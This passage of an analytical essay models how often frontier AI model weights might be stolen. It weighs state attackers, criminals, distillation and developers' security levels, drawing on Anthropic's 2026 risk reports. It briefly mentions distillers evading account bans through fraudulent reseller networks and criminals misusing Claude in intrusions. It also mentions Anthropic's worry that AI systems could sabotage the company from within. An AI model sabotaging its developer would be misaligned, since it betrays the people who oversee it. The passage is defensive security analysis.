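In the fourth row, the same state gets most of what it wants by distilling frontier models, so it tries to steal weights only once every twenty years. Expected thefts fall to 0.04 a year, which supports the first hypothesis.

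The state has to make 0.45 attempts a year, or about one every 27 months, for weight thefts to match the cryptocurrency rate. The dispute between the hypotheses is therefore about how often the strongest states together make a serious attempt. Weight theft is rarer than coin theft if they make one every decade or two, but not if they make one every couple of years.

These results depend as much on the state's success probability as on its attempt rate. If that probability were 20% instead of 40%, the third row's total would fall from 0.22 to 0.12 expected thefts. Money-driven attackers affect the total much less. Doubling their attempts in that row, from 0.2 to 0.4, would raise it only from 0.22 to 0.24, so an analyst gains more from studying the motives of states than those of criminals.

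### Why a single discount is a poor correction

In the scenarios, an analyst can't account for weights being harder to sell than coins by applying one discount to the cryptocurrency rate. The right multiplier is 0.1, 1.1 or 0.2, depending entirely on the state, and 1.1 raises the rate.

Multiplying only scales the rate for attackers already in the record, so it leaves out a state that has never stolen coins. It also treats all weights alike, although a state may badly want an unreleased model that speeds up research and have no interest in last year's chatbot.

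A discount based only on resale value implicitly counts zero attempts by the strongest states to steal weights. Nobody knows how often those states try, so there is a reasonable case for adjusting a real number rather than adding a made-up one. But it is better to write down a guess, which other people can dispute, than to leave the assumption of zero unstated.

For some models, zero is close enough. A small company whose image generator interests only hobbyists, for example, could use a discounted rate without much error. The error is also modest in the fourth scenario, where the discount gives 0.02 expected thefts a year and the fuller calculation gives 0.04.

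The discount causes worse errors when a developer uses it to decide what to defend against. Suppose a developer in the replacement scenario cuts the success probability of money-driven attackers from 10% to 1%. Expected thefts fall from 0.22 to about 0.20. If the developer instead cuts the state's success probability from 40% to 10%, expected thefts fall to 0.07. An analyst who used only the discount would see no benefit in the second improvement, because the calculation leaves out the state.

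### Models that speed up AI research

States could want weights much more if models get better at AI research, because a lead in AI that speeds up research can compound. Dean expected American developers to tighten security in 2026 for this reason.

He put America's lead over China at about six months. If the leading developer's model doubled that developer's pace of research while its rival continued at the old pace, the gap would grow to eighteen months after a year, because the leader would have made two years' worth of progress and the rival one. With enough chips and researchers, a rival that stole the weights could start from the leader's position and work faster from then on, which is worth far more than a two-month lead over the best free model.

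Anthropic described a similar danger in its August 2026 assessment, which Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company wrote that if an authoritarian regime built a self-reinforcing lead in AI, that lead could turn into sudden advances in warfare and surveillance of citizens. The passage doesn't mention stolen weights, but a government that believed this claim would have a strong reason to steal them, or to fear that a rival had.

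Anthropic didn't think its models had reached that point. Its internal test checks whether a model can find the cause of research problems that its staff have already solved. According to Zvi, Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%, and it reported a score of 62.8%. The test excludes problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably, so 62.8% is more impressive than it looks.

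The most useful models for research may also be ones that outsiders can't use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. The company had no plans to release it, so outsiders have little chance to distil it. But the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so Model 2 alone may not have raised demand much.

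### Closing off the substitutes

Restricted releases and defences against distillation make the fourth scenario more like the third. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic expects this. The company listed stricter customer checks, limits on customers' ability to prevent data storage, and defences against distillation. Each makes it harder to use a model without safeguards by other routes, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

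How far distillation has gone depends on whether the defences against it work. Anthropic replaces some of a model's reasoning with shorter summaries so that a distiller has less to learn from. Its researchers tested this by training base models on the resulting transcripts. The summaries clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. By the August report's cut-off date, these defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic called their resistance to deliberate attack "not yet highly robust".

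Account bans haven't stopped distillation either. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. So Chinese developers probably still had a usable substitute for stealing weights in 2026, which for now favours the first hypothesis.

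Even if distillation became impossible, some distillers would use open-weight models or do their own research rather than turn to theft. If the state in the scenarios increased its attempts from 0.05 a year to 0.2, rather than to 0.5, expected thefts would be 0.10 a year, half the cryptocurrency rate. That is still two and a half times the rate with distillation available, so a developer should improve the security of its weights before blocking distillation.

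### AI tools for weaker attackers

Weaker attackers could also become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual hackers. The claim is based on misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

In several of the cases, Anthropic suspects the criminals belonged to ShinyHunters, the extortion group. In one, the attackers used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to force a payment.

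These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, and it doesn't claim they are typical. The victims it describes include an airline, an energy company and a French retail chain. It identifies none of the victims as a frontier AI developer. A customer database that employees use all day is also easier to copy than a set of weights behind special controls.

In the decision rule, better tools raise the probability of success and lower the cost of the operation. Suppose they take money-driven attackers from 0.2 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, to one attempt a year with a 20% chance. Those attackers would then account for 0.20 expected thefts a year, as many as in the direct transfer from cryptocurrency, and the first hypothesis would fail even with no state involved.

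Gangs seem unlikely to use AI to steal weights soon. The same tools make it easier to rob exchanges and extort airlines, which have already paid thieves well, so gangs will probably use them there first. Banerjee considers it very unlikely that weak groups will gain enough from AI to steal weights from leading developers. He says he wouldn't worry about them anyway, because states would be more frightening. But a gang that failed to get its ransom might publish the weights, which would make them available to every state and every other gang.

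Cheap tools may also encourage strong attackers by making them harder to identify. According to Anthropic, investigators can no longer reliably infer who carried out an attack from its sophistication. If this halved China's chance of being blamed in the earlier example, the expected cost of retaliation would fall from $500 million to $250 million. The attempt on the $3 billion model would then be worthwhile with a 9% chance of success instead of 17%.

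### Which attackers developers plan to stop

Anthropic's current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), cover attacks by criminal gangs, hacktivists, corporate spies, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. They don't cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that use new, targeted attack chains. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company acknowledges that it couldn't stop such attackers and says it thinks no other frontier developer could either.

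So the protections mainly target attackers with weak reasons to steal weights and don't cover those with the strongest reasons. In the replacement scenario they would prevent few thefts, because the state commits nine in ten. They are still worth having, because without them a developer might be such an easy target that many more criminals would try to steal its weights for ransom.

North Korea is hard to classify. Its largest cryptocurrency thefts targeted particular companies, so they don't count as untargeted state hacking, but hackers who start by compromising an engineer's laptop may not need any new technique. A developer with ASL-3 protections therefore can't be sure it is prepared for the group behind the rate of cryptocurrency theft.

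In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its policy's coverage of insiders. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning in its list of changes. The company was mainly concerned that many people might use an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. For AI research, it was more worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within.

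That reasoning is sensible for the dangers it considers, but it doesn't apply to a government that wants one copy for its own laboratories. Such a government wouldn't need many users and might find an employee to help.

The July 2026 version of the policy links security to what a model can do. The next table compares Anthropic's own plans with what it recommends for the whole industry.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
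|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Guard against opportunistic theft |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3 | Roughly RAND's fourth security level |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research into much stronger security | Roughly RAND's fourth level, plus controls on insiders with full access |

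The company treats the last column as a goal and doesn't promise to meet it alone. It argues that a developer which stopped to improve its security might fall behind less careful ones. But it recognises in the policy that the right defence depends on who wants the model. It recommends preparing for the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety agreement, and says that developers within one needn't treat each other as threats to their weights.

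The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework took a similar approach, though the company may have changed the details since. It recommended roughly RAND's second security level for models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, the third for models that substantially speed up AI research, and the fourth for models that could automate it. This fits the evidence that models capable of AI research will attract the strongest thieves. But RAND's second level is expected to stop only opportunistic professionals, and both spies and crime syndicates would want a model that is very good at hacking.

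### Is the fourth level enough?

Anthropic wants developers of models that automate research to make a strong case that the weights are protected from theft, even by teams backed by "top-tier states". It also suggests that RAND's fourth security level would probably be enough. These two positions don't fit together well, because the fourth level should stop a standard state operation but not a top-priority one. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, made the same objection to an earlier plan of this kind. The essay predicted that such weights would be among the world's most sought-after resources.

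The decision rule partly justifies the fourth level. If a standard operation has a 40% chance of success, the state that values a model at $3 billion can expect to gain about $1.17 billion, against $510 million in costs and retaliation, so it tries. If the developer reaches the fourth level and cuts that chance to 5%, the expected gain falls to about $150 million, and a standard operation no longer makes sense.

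The state could launch a top-priority operation instead. If this restored the 40% chance of stealing the model but cost $1 billion, the total cost with retaliation would be $1.5 billion, still more than the expected gain. The state should then give up despite the 40% chance of success. If the model were worth $6 billion, the state should go ahead, because the expected gain would be about $2.37 billion. A state that can reuse existing tools would pay less than $1 billion and might try sooner.

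The security a developer needs depends heavily on how much an attacker values the weights, which the developer can't see, so measures that work against every kind of thief are especially useful. Examples include limits on how fast data can leave a data centre and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists both among ten controls the company uses. It also reports that Anthropic withheld the weaknesses of six of the ten, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work.

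In a roadmap published by June 2026, Anthropic aimed to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It was also researching more unusual defences because it might "at some point in the future" face the world's best-resourced attackers. But if a top state already makes an attempt every two years on average, as in the replacement scenario, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 40%, so a developer can't assume that such attackers are still years away.

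Developers could also replace some of the invented numbers with real ones. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan to set out fake model weights, which would reveal intruders looking for the real ones. A record of who accessed the fakes would be direct evidence about attempts. It would need to separate weak attackers from strong ones, because total attempts could fall from 2 a year to 0.7 while the number of thefts stayed the same.
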